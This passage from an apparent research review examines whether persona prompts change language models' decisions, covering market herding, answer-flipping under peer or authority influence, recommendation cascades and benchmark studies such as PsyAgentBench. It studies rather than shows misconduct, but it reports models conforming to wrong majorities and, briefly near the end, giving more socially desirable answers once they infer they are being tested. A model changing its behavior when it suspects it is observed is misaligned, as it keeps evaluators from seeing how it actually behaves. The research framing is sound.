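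One demonstration had two influencers, four herd followers, two value investors and a contrarian, who could send each other messages. The share started at its fundamental value of $28. The influencers called it undervalued, the herd followers repeated the claim and bought, and by round 2 the price had reached $30.80, 10 percent above that value. Then the influencers called it overvalued, the herd followers changed their minds too, and the price fell back. The herd followers cited "collective sentiment" as a reason for their decisions.

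This looks like the herding that Hansen and Lee could not find, but it is a single demonstration lasting five rounds. It has no comparison market in which the same four traders lacked the herding role, so the messages alone might have influenced them. Models often change their answers after seeing a peer's, even without a personality. The herd follower role, like the strict judge role, also names the behavior already, so the result is weak evidence about whether models infer biases from a personality.

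### Tasks and prompts compared

These experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain why some personalities changed the decisions and others didn't.

Borman and colleagues gave GPT-4 five options, including three with no best answer among them, so the character could decide among those three without making the choice worse. Hansen and Lee's traders could quickly calculate what to do from a price and a probability. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however. With fast prices, the share of rational decisions ranged from 37 to 98 percent across the four models, so a character could still have made a large difference.

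The studies also gave the model different instructions. Borman and colleagues told it to make sure that every action fitted its personality traits, and to consider each aspect of the personality before deciding. Hansen and Lee told it to play a greedy and fearful human, but the same profile also gave it the goal of maximizing its payoff. The style-switching traders also had to weigh their character against a profit goal, and they mostly pursued profit. The profiles of the original participants are a partial exception, because they included an instruction to behave as such a person would be expected to, but they described no temperament that the model could have acted on.

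Finally, some personalities included a specific action. Loss-averse traders postpone changes, momentum traders follow trends, and herd followers follow the herd. Greed and fear don't specify an action, since either could lead a trader to buy, sell or stay out. Hansen and Lee's models did herd when the prompt was explicit enough. In one set of runs, each round included a note indicating when following the herd was the best choice. With slow prices, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 then herded in 75 percent of their decisions and Claude 3.7 in 40 percent, but Nova Pro still never herded. The models' average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency.

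None of these experiments separates the three explanations, but a small extension of Hansen and Lee's could. Researchers could describe each trader as someone who trusts the crowd, then vary whether the prompt mentions maximizing payoff and whether it explicitly tells the trader to stay in character. In the fast-price version, following the crowd always loses money on average, so a trader that herded despite the payoff instruction would be acting on its character at the expense of its payoff.

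## How a confident character sways other models

The traders in the market experiments mostly saw only each other's purchases and sales. Many systems now let models read each other's answers and arguments too. A developer may have three copies of a model answer a question, show each copy what the others wrote, let them revise their answers, and take a majority vote. If one copy plays an expert and so states higher confidence, and the others defer to it, that copy could change the group's verdict without changing its own answer.

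### Counting changed answers

The usual measure of giving way is the flip rate, the share of answers that models change after seeing what others answered:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} I(a,q)$$

*Q* is the set of questions, *A* is the set of models in the group, and *I(a,q)* is 1 if model *a* changes its answer to question *q* and 0 if it doesn't. If five models answer ten questions and change 12 of their 50 answers, the flip rate is 24 percent. The flip rate includes every change, whether or not it improved the answer.

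Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with a single peer, which was just a line in the prompt saying that "Agent A" thinks the answer is, for example, C. They chose the peer's answer by its rank in GPT-4o mini's own token probabilities. The model changed its answer 48 percent of the time when the peer gave its second choice, and 29 percent of the time when the peer gave its least likely option.

They explain this by the gap between self-confidence and perceived confidence in the peer. Self-confidence is the probability the model gives its own answer, and perceived confidence is the probability it gives the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. A model that gives its own answer 45 percent and the peer's 40 percent is much more likely to switch than one that gives them 90 and 5 percent. But "perceived confidence" is a misleading name, because the peer never indicates how sure it is. The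 result shows that models switch easily between answers they find about equally plausible, and they would do so whether the peer was timid or confident.

The researchers then described the peer and always assigned it the model's second-choice answer. The table shows the flip rates on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and on a difficult subset of GPQA.

| Description of the peer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
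|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 58% |
| Expert in the question's field | 55% | 72% |
| Expert in another field | 48% | 46% |
| Graduate degree | 50% | 56% |
| High school diploma | 44% | 48% |
| Employer | 57% | 71% |
| Employee | 53% | 71% |

Across both sets, experts in the right field changed 55 percent of answers and experts in the wrong field changed 48 percent, so the relevance of the expertise evidently made a difference. But an employee also had more influence than a peer with no description, so authority can't explain the whole effect. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 45 percent to 40 percent after an expert in the right field had spoken, and to 41 percent after one in the wrong field.

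All these labels describe the peer, while GPT-4o mini, the model being tested, had no persona. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to a character, not how playing that character affects a model. In another experiment, with groups of five, Cho and colleagues told the tested models "Please be stubborn" or "Please be agreeable". On MMLU-Pro, the flip rate was 55 percent with each instruction and also without one. On opinion questions, models told to be stubborn changed their answers 46 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those told to be agreeable. This is evidence against role-personality mimicry, at least when the instruction is a single sentence.

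### Being believed and standing firm

A character can win an argument because others yield to it more easily or because it yields less easily itself. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) measures these separately. A persona's trustworthiness is the share of cases in which a model without a persona adopts its position. Its insistence is the share of cases in which a model playing the persona does not adopt the position of a model without one. The researchers had language models write the opening arguments in advance and reused them, so only the persona differed between runs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 discussed 455 science questions and tried to persuade each other about 854 debatable claims.

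The personas were genders and races. The table shows how often a model without a persona changed its stance on a claim after one round.

| Who argues | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% | 38% | 75% |
| Man | 72% | 41% | 77% |
| Woman | 77% | 45% | 80% |
| White person | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| Black person | 78% | 48% | 82% |

Li and colleagues describe this as lower trust in advantaged groups, but the first row suggests a different emphasis. Calling the speaker a man made it slightly more persuasive than giving it no persona, and calling it a woman increased its persuasiveness further. Calling it White lowered its persuasiveness by 2 to 4 points, while calling it Black raised it by 7 to 10. Most of the gap between the races therefore comes from extra deference to the Black persona. Models also tended to side with their own group. When both sides had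 race personas, Gemini changed its stance 34 percent of the time on average, but 46 percent of the time when the two personas were the same.

The most and least insistent personas differed by 4.7 points on average, less than the 6.7-point gap for trustworthiness. Li and colleagues conclude that men and White people are less insistent, but the evidence for men is thin. On the science questions, models playing men gave way at most 1.6 points more often than models playing women. On the debatable claims, GPT-4o and Gemini held out slightly more often as men. If the models were acting out the stereotype of the stubborn man, we would expect a larger gap that was always in the same direction.

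None of those personas was confident or timid. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested temperament directly, in debates between two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The three spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. For questions on which the two sides had disagreed beforehand, the researchers counted how often the debate ended with each side's answer. Across ten pairings of models, the stronger model had less influence when it spoke last than when it spoke first.

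Making one side less agreeable gave that side more influence. When the stronger model spoke last, making it disagreeable restored some of its influence and made the group more accurate. Extraversion, the trait psychologists link to overconfidence, had a less consistent effect on influence and mainly changed how much the models wrote. The personality prompts included instructions on how to behave, so the disagreeable model may have resisted the others because it was told to. That could also explain why it held firm when the models told only to be stubborn did not.

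### Changing nothing but the title

An expert may also persuade others by making better arguments. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, separated the title from the arguments in a judging panel of two models. The first judge was always "General Public". The second had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or expert, but otherwise the same role description. The two discussed a pair of texts for twelve turns and scored both out of 10, a task that rarely has a definite right answer. The researchers recorded which text the second judge preferred after its first turn, then counted how often the first judge shared that preference at later points.

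In free discussion, agreement usually rose. With an expert on the panel, agreement for DeepSeek R1 rose from 83 to 95 percent on one set of texts. In a controlled version, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two members of the public and changed only the second speaker's title. The table shows agreement at the first and last turns.

| Title of the second judge | DeepSeek R1, first set (80 pairs) | DeepSeek R1, second set (60 pairs) | GPT-4o, first set | GPT-4o, second set |
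|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Public | 94% → 99% | 87% → 90% | 91% → 98% | 72% → 73% |
| Judge | 88% → 99% | 85% → 98% | 54% → 60% | 63% → 67% |
| Expert | 85% → 100% | 87% → 98% | 65% → 70% | 57% → 53% |

At the first turn, the first judge has heard nothing from the second. The lower agreement with titled judges at that point must therefore come mostly from the second judge, which scored the texts differently when it was labelled an expert in the transcript, even though the statements attributed to it were the same. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works less through active deference than through the titled judge keeping to its position while the other adapts.

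The evidence that the other judge adapts because of the title is weaker. On the second set, DeepSeek R1 ended up agreeing with the expert on 59 of 60 pairs and with the member of the public on 54. On the first set, it agreed almost completely with everyone. GPT-4o agreed less with titled judges than with the member of the public, mainly because its titled judges often gave both texts the same score and the first judge seldom did the same.

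A peer's title also sways models less than its reputation does. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small models an argument from a peer described as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They measured how far each description shifted the odds between the peer's answer and the model's own.

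| Change in the description | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record → strong record | odds × 1.8 | odds × 2.4 | odds × 6.7 |
| Member of the public → professor | odds × 1.1 | odds × 1.0 | odds × 2.2 |

A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A made-up record of success in a persona prompt may therefore sway other models more than a made-up job, if those models can read the prompt.

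### One overconfident model in a panel of three

An invented case shows how these effects could combine. Three copies of a model have to decide whether a contract clause is enforceable, and it isn't. The first copy gets it wrong and the other two get it right, so a vote now would give the right answer. Before the vote, each copy reads the other two answers, and then all three may revise their own at the same time.

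Without any persona, suppose that the first copy keeps its wrong answer with a probability of 60 percent, the second switches to it with a probability of 30 percent, and the third with a probability of 10 percent. The majority is wrong if at least two copies end up with the wrong answer:

$$0.6 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.9 + 0.6 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.23$$

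Now the developer tells the first copy that it is a brilliant lawyer who is never wrong. It gives the same answer as before but reports 99 percent confidence instead of 70. This could make the other copies switch to its answer more often, make the first copy keep its answer when they disagree, or both.

| Effect of the character | First copy stays wrong | Second copy switches | Third copy switches | Wrong majority |
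|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 23% |
| The others give way more | 60% | 40% | 15% | 32% |
| The first copy holds firm | 90% | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| Both | 90% | 40% | 15% | 45% |

The chance of a wrong verdict almost doubles, although the character never changed the first copy's initial answer.

Researchers have found that some personas raise the confidence a model states. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether confident wording sways other models. They had up to nine fictitious participants give the same wrong answer to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. All the models they tested conformed more when the participants wrote things like "I am sure it is Kings" than when they used a neutral tone. Hesitant wording lowered conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. Models also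 conformed more on questions where their own answer had a low probability, so the second copy in the example would be more likely to switch than the third if it was less sure.

However, those participants were unanimous, and the researchers wrote their lines. The lawyer in the example is alone against two, and its confidence comes from a persona prompt. *CRAwDAD* (2025) comes closer, with two models that debate and state a confidence figure. It reports that more confident arguments persuaded the other model more often, but its results don't show whether the stated figure or a better argument was responsible. It also records 577 cases in which the first speaker was more than 90 percent sure of a wrong answer and the debate corrected it. Models may disregard such figures, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training them to use a peer's stated confidence. It is therefore an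 assumption that a lone overconfident character would raise the switching rates, as in the table.

Length might matter as much as tone, since expert roles make answers longer. In one example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), several models each gave the right answer in one sentence, another gave a wrong answer in five sentences, and the model reading them all adopted the five-sentence answer. One example can't show how often this happens.

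The claim that the character makes the first copy hold firm is also partly an assumption. Disagreeable models and titled judges held firm, but being disagreeable is different from being overconfident.

There is better evidence for the last step, from changed answers to a wrong group verdict. Batra and colleagues compared three copies of a model that debated questions with three copies that reconsidered the same questions alone. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common with debate. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time, so one confident character would more often strengthen a wrong majority than overturn a right one. The copies in these debates had no personas, and no one appears to have tested the whole chain starting with an overconfident character.

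### Early recommendations that fail to correct themselves

A panel of three stops after the vote, but in a recommendation system each model's choice can become evidence for the next, and an early mistake can grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 48 newly written songs. Each simulated listener had an age, a gender, a country and favorite genres. The listener chose four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

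For each model, 1,440 listeners chose songs without seeing others' recommendations, which measured each song's own appeal. The researchers then ran 16 separate worlds of 720 listeners, who acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In half of these worlds, the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list. For those worlds, the table shows how closely the songs' popularity among later listeners followed the choices of the first 30, and how closely their overall popularity followed their own appeal. The human figures come from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands.

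| | Correlation with the first 30 listeners | Correlation with the songs' own appeal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 listeners almost entirely determined the ranking for the other 690, whatever the songs were like. The stronger models' rankings were much closer to the songs' own appeal.

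A cascade corrects itself if later listeners move back towards the songs they would have chosen on their own. To check, Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world. Among people, the rank correlation with the songs' own appeal rose from 0.58 to 0.66 when the list was sorted by popularity, and from 0.63 to 0.77 when it wasn't. Among the models, the average change was close to zero with a sorted list, and its direction varied from model to model. Correction requires preferences that are strong relative to the influence of the counts. Models that reason before answering drifted less, but they didn't reliably correct themselves either. The comparison with people is loose because the people heard the music, while the models only read lyrics. A longer sequence might still have corrected itself.

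The listeners' personas described their tastes but not their temperament, so the experiment can't show whether an overconfident listener is more likely to start a cascade. A confident tone couldn't sway the next listener, who sees only a number. An overconfident listener could have more influence than others only by being among the first to choose and by recommending all four of its songs where a cautious listener would recommend one.

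## Following the wording of the prompt or playing a character

Some of the clearest shifts described so far, such as those of the strict judge, the herd followers and the loss-averse traders, came from prompts that named the behavior the researchers then measured. If a developer tells a model to "be overconfident" and it gives high confidence figures, the result mostly shows that the model follows instructions.

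A model that takes a hard history quiz and rates its confidence in each answer may give high ratings for at least three reasons. If the prompt says "State high confidence in every answer", the model only has to follow the instruction. If the prompt instead describes a trader who has won every bet for ten years and never asks for advice, the model has to infer how such a person would rate their answers, because the description mentions neither confidence nor quizzes. If the prompt says that the quiz replicates a famous study in which people overrated themselves, the model may reproduce the published result from its training data.

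The model could give the same figures in all three cases, but each case leads to different expectations about how it will behave on other tasks. If it inferred the figures from the trader's character, it might also infer how the trader would judge a rumor or a job applicant. If it followed an instruction about confidence, the figures are not evidence about its other judgments. If it reproduced a known experimental result, the effect may disappear when the task no longer resembles the experiment.

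### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these processes by rerunning classic psychology experiments on language models. The resulting benchmark, PsyAgentBench (August 2026), varies the prompt, the content and the persona. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the same task as a routine exercise, which Bose calls the blind condition. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The model has no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others"). Each experiment therefore has 12 combinations, and the released data contain 41,904 trials.

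The best-known of the experiments is Solomon Asch's conformity test. A participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37 percent of the time. In the invented version, the models matched strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows how often they conformed.

| Model | Content | Blind | Named | Named, with the agreeable persona |
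|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, never conformed when the prompt didn't name Asch's experiment, but conformed more than twice as often as people do when it did. The model had not misjudged the lines. In one reply, it wrote that it was following the group even though the correct line was 15 units long. It seems to have been acting out, and exaggerating, the conformity that the experiment is famous for.

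People seem harder to influence in this way. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. Those were different experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive.

However, Bose used the phrase "Asch conformity experiment", which is practically an instruction to conform, so gpt-oss-120B may have just followed it. That alone doesn't explain why the rate fell from 83.3 to 39.2 percent on the invented task, where the prompt also named the experiment. The model's familiarity with the original probably contributed.

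The larger Llama model conformed when the prompt both named the experiment and assigned the agreeable persona, but hardly ever on invented content. Anyone who tested only the textbook version would have concluded that an agreeable persona makes this model give in to groups, but an agreeable person would presumably also give in about strings of symbols. The comparison is rough because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10 percent on the symbols even without a group.

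### Effects that reversed or never appeared

Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. One tested framing, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. They tend to prefer the sure outcome when the description speaks of lives saved, and the gamble when it speaks of lives lost, although the outcomes are the same. The measure is

$$\text{framing effect} = P(\text{sure} \mid \text{gains}) - P(\text{sure} \mid \text{losses})$$

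When the prompt named the experiment but gave no persona, the model chose the sure option 99.4 percent of the time for gains and 37.5 percent of the time for losses. The effect, which is the difference between these two rates, was 0.62, compared with about 0.50 in people.

| Condition | Disagreeable | No persona | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook content, blind | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Textbook content, named | −0.32 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
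| Invented content, blind | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Invented content, named | −0.46 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Without a persona, the effect again depended on the name, but this time it was larger on invented content. The model can't have produced this increase by recalling the published percentages, though it may know the general pattern and apply it to new material. Each kind of content had only one scenario, so the increase could also come from those particular scenarios.

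The disagreeable persona reversed the effect, so the model favored the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. The usual picture of a skeptical person doesn't suggest this pattern. The model may have identified the expected result and produced the opposite because the prompt described it as comfortable disagreeing. If so, the persona changed how the model responded to the experiment rather than how it weighed risks. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the disagreeable sentence cut the choice of the sure option from nearly always to about half the time even in the blind condition.

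Two effects did not depend on the name. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. It was zero in nine of the 12 combinations and never larger than 0.02 in either direction, compared with about 0.35 in people. The sunk-cost fallacy is at least as famous as Asch's experiment, so models evidently don't reproduce every known result when they read its name. But the test was easy, because the prompt said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. He and Liu's models also avoided this error, with or without a personality.

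The other was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The number had no effect when the model could already answer the question correctly. When Bose asked about an invented quantity, the model's answer was nearly the same as the number, which is arguably sensible when no other information is available. The name made little difference in either case.

A model may also show a textbook effect that the people in a particular study don't. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), a model without a persona showed reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The human sample did not, and neither did the model when it was given profiles of the respondents. If the study had compared the model only with the textbook effect, the version without a persona would have wrongly seemed more human.

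### When the persona fixes the outcome

PsyAgentBench also includes a reciprocity task. Another participant, whose lines Bose scripted, either does the model a favor or doesn't, then makes a burdensome request. People comply more readily after a favor. The agreeable persona complied 100 percent of the time and the disagreeable one about 0 percent, whether or not they had received the favor. Bose calls this persona dominance. Because the persona determined whether the model complied, the task measures the effect of the persona sentence rather than reciprocity.

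An experimenter who ran only the version with the favor could easily miss this, because the agreeable character would seem to return favors and the disagreeable one would seem ungrateful, as people expect. The version without the favor shows that neither character took the favor into account. Without a persona, a favor raised compliance in one condition and lowered it in another, so the model had no stable tendency to reciprocate for a persona to strengthen.

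The wording of the personas probably explains much of this. A sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to grant requests and follow the group, and one about being comfortable disagreeing is close to an instruction to refuse. Bose therefore treats all the persona results as effects of these two sentences, not of agreeableness as a trait. This reading is right and applies to other studies too. For instance, Chen and colleagues' extraverted judge was told to speak with confidence before it rated its confidence.

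A useful check is to show the persona description to someone who knows nothing about personality psychology and ask which answer it calls for. If they can tell from the words alone, the experiment can't show whether the model followed the wording or inferred how the character would answer. However, a prompt that describes the measured behavior doesn't always produce it. Cho and colleagues' instruction to be stubborn described exactly what they measured, but it didn't affect how often answers changed on exam questions.

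A persona can also change how often a model refuses to answer. In another task, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt named the textbook groups and the experiment, the model refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona, but only 2.5 percent as the agreeable character and 1.9 percent as the disagreeable one. Both characters reduced refusals despite being opposites, so having a description apparently mattered more than its content. Refusals therefore filter the answers differently with and without a persona, which complicates any comparison of favoritism between the two.

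The main weakness of PsyAgentBench is that all its results except those on conformity come from one model. Naming mattered greatly for gpt-oss-120B and not at all for two Llama models without a persona, so the pattern in the other tasks may well differ in other models.

### Personas that changed the questionnaire but hardly the behavior

If a model works out a character and keeps to it, the character should appear both in its answers about itself and in its behavior. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* on 12 models with two personas, one agreeable and one self-disciplined. The models filled in personality questionnaires under each persona and under neutral prompts.

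Each persona also had a matching task. For agreeableness, the model answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Han and colleagues counted how often the model switched to the user's answer. For self-discipline, the model played a card game in which it chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card took points away and ended the game.

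Han and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted which prompt the model had received. They used logistic regression, in which an increase of one standard deviation in a measure multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{\beta}$, where β is the measure's coefficient.

| Persona | Measure | β across three ways of wording the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
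| Agreeable | Giving way to the user | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-disciplined | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-disciplined | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The study gives a typical β of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52. The typical β for giving way is 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. So a reader could easily tell from the questionnaires which models had the agreeable persona, but could hardly do better than guess from the moral verdicts.

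The persona prompt called the model "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and the questionnaire asked about much the same qualities, so the model could answer by restating its prompt. The effect nearly disappeared in the dilemma, where the model had to work out that an agreeable person might defer to the user. This difference counts against the model playing a character consistently, and the overlap in wording between the prompt and the questionnaire may explain it.

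But the tasks may have been poor tests of whether the models took on the character. The card prompt told the models to maximize total points, and a disciplined player with that goal would calculate the best number of cards, which need not be small. The dilemma prompt asked for the most ethical decision. The models therefore had a role and a competing goal, as Hansen and Lee's traders did when their investor profiles did not have the expected effect. However, one wording required "strict accordance" with the assigned identity, and even that made little difference.

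Pooling the models could also hide effects. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the direction of the effect differed between models, and opposite effects partly cancel in a combined estimate.

Another objection is that broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, where the correlation is rarely above 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this objection in 11 models by comparing the Big Five questionnaire with questions about what the model intended to do in the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on three of the four tasks, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing.

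For giving way to others, however, the correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. A model's earlier statement about itself seems to have worked much like an instruction, affecting behavior only while it was in the conversation. Adding personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the cases, but it didn't restore the link to behavior in any of the nine models that lacked it.

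Models' answers can be a poor match for their behavior even when the questionnaire was written for models rather than people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a questionnaire about typical model habits, such as refusing harmless requests. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

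### Evidence that decisions can move too

Newer results count less against the idea of a consistent character. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 11 small decision tasks. They had first tried the tasks on people and kept only those in which people's decisions matched their questionnaire answers. They then gave 14 models a high or low level of each Big Five trait (a target of 4 or 2 on a five-point scale). In 12 of the models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by 0.54 points in its decisions and 0.31 in its self-reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.56 and 0.19.

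Yang and colleagues stress this gap, but the same figures show that the personas affected decisions. The two targets are 2 points apart, so a model that ignored its persona and always got the same score would miss them by at least 1 point on average. All 14 models came closer than that. Some of this effect may come from the models' written reasons, however, because the AI judge scored each decision together with the reason given for it, and a reason can sound in character even when the decision doesn't fit the persona.

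The study also tested ways of bringing decisions closer to self-reports. Reminding the model of its persona just before the decision narrowed the gap in six of seven models, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened it in four. The models apparently had the information they needed about the character but didn't always use it unless the prompt referred to it again.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared models with high and low levels of each of five personality traits on standard tests of ability. In 14 of 19 comparisons, the results matched predictions from research on people. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 14 or more matches about 3 percent of the time, but they probably weren't. The study's percentages for three of the traits also imply at least 23 comparisons, so one of its figures must be wrong.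 Still, restating a trait description can produce a questionnaire answer more easily than a test score.

### Descriptions without outcome words

The most direct way to test whether a model is inferring how a character would behave or just following the wording of the prompt is to describe the character without mentioning the behavior of interest. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *Consistent but Biased*, using a simulated hospital department that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Models played the staff, and the one playing the chair decided whether to operate now or do more tests first. The medical reports were identical in every run.

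Bai and colleagues wrote two versions of the descriptions of an autocratic and an avoidant chair. One version gave rules of conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly or shifting the burden of the decision to the family. In the other, they described only temperament and motives and banned words that could point to a decision, such as "surgery", "test", "family", "delay" and "wait".

| Behavior | No persona | Persona written as rules | Persona written as traits |
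|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair operates now | 57% | 93% | 78% |
| Autocratic chair leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic chair's plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair operates now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant chair's tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in deciding | 0% | 78% | 8% |

Descriptions that gave only traits kept 57 percent of the autocratic effect on operating now and 76 percent of the avoidant effect. This is good evidence that a model can infer a decision from a temperament, because the verdicts changed in the expected direction even though the descriptions didn't name them.

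The model inferred only some behavior from the personas, though, taking on the characters' haste or hesitation but not their negligence. The prompt described the autocratic chair as "inclined to stop weighing further evidence", but that chair overlooked no more warning signs than a chair without a persona. The avoidant chair was described as liking to spread responsibility over as many people as possible, but it still rarely brought in the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress behavior that violates medical norms, which one could test on models with less of that training.

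Explicit rules didn't always work either. The avoidant chair was told to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3 percent of runs and mostly ordered more tests instead. The trait results come from one main model and a small set of cases. The deputy's prompt also changed along with the chair's, so the results show the combined effect of both changes.

Removing the words that hinted at how a character should behave weakened the persona's effect more in games. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same possible moves but different stories, about a disease, a computer fault and a theft. They measured how similarly a persona behaved across the games by correlating its patterns of behavior. For a character who "prefers learning through conversation and discussion", the correlation was 0.22, and it fell to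 0.01 when they rewrote the description in abstract terms. For a second character, it fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

Part of the drop may be because the abstract version, which used the phrase "dialogic sense-making", was more obscure as well as less concrete. The character still chose to talk more than the average persona in all three games, so the model was still inferring something from the character, but the effect was only about a fifth to two fifths as strong as before.

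The same study tested a confident and decisive character, which is closer to an overconfident role. The character's behavior was fairly consistent across the games in Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.73, but not in gpt-oss-120B, where the correlation was −0.15. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how the models gathered information as the persona did. A persona that makes a model act confidently in one task may therefore have a quite different effect in another.

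### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table lists five tests, what each explanation predicts, and whether anyone has run them.

| Test | Obeying the wording | Inferring from the character | Performing a known result | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the character without outcome words | The shift disappears | The shift remains | The shift depends on recognizing the task | Yes, by Bai and colleagues and by Wang, Lester and Srivastava, but not for stated confidence |
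| Name the experiment or hide its name | No difference, unless the name hints at the answer | No difference | The shift appears when the prompt names the experiment | Yes, by Bose, mostly on one model |
| Give the experiment a false name | The model follows any hint in the false name | The false name has no effect | The model produces the result that the false name is known for | No |
| Combine the role with an instruction to be accurate | The shift shrinks | The shift can remain | Unclear | Only in part |
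| Measure several behaviors of one character | Only the behaviors that the prompt names change | Related behaviors change together | Only familiar tasks show a change | Yes, by Bai and colleagues, in one medical setting |

An experimenter could test a false name by giving gpt-oss-120B a framing task and calling it a replication of Asch's experiment, without using the word "conformity". If the framing effect still appeared, any mention of a psychology study may be enough to make the model look for the expected answer. If the effect appeared only when the task was correctly named, the model must be using information about that particular experiment. Bose proposes false labels as a next step but has not tried them.

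Adding an instruction to be accurate can help show whether a model is playing an overconfident character or only following a request for high confidence figures. Overconfident people want their estimates to be accurate and still set them too high, so a model that had worked out such a character should stay overconfident despite the instruction. If the model were only following the wording, the two requests would conflict, and it should compromise or drop one. If the overconfidence disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, since the model might have worked out the character and then stopped playing it.

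Han and colleagues' card game and Hansen and Lee's market both combined a role with a goal of doing well, but neither study tested the same role without that goal.

One experiment could cover most of the table for overconfidence. It would use the trader who has won every bet, with words such as "sure", "certain" and "confident" banned, and an unlucky trader as the opposite character. Each would answer new quiz questions and rate its answers, with and without a request for accurate ratings, and then make a few other judgments that an overconfident person would probably get wrong in the same direction.

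A model may recognize an experiment even if the prompt doesn't name it. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports earlier findings that models give more socially desirable answers once they infer that they are taking a personality test. Using new questions in an ordinary-looking task would make recognition less likely. Truth probes, which look for a model's own assessment in its internal state, would also help, because a model can recognize a test without its output showing it.

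## What changes inside the model

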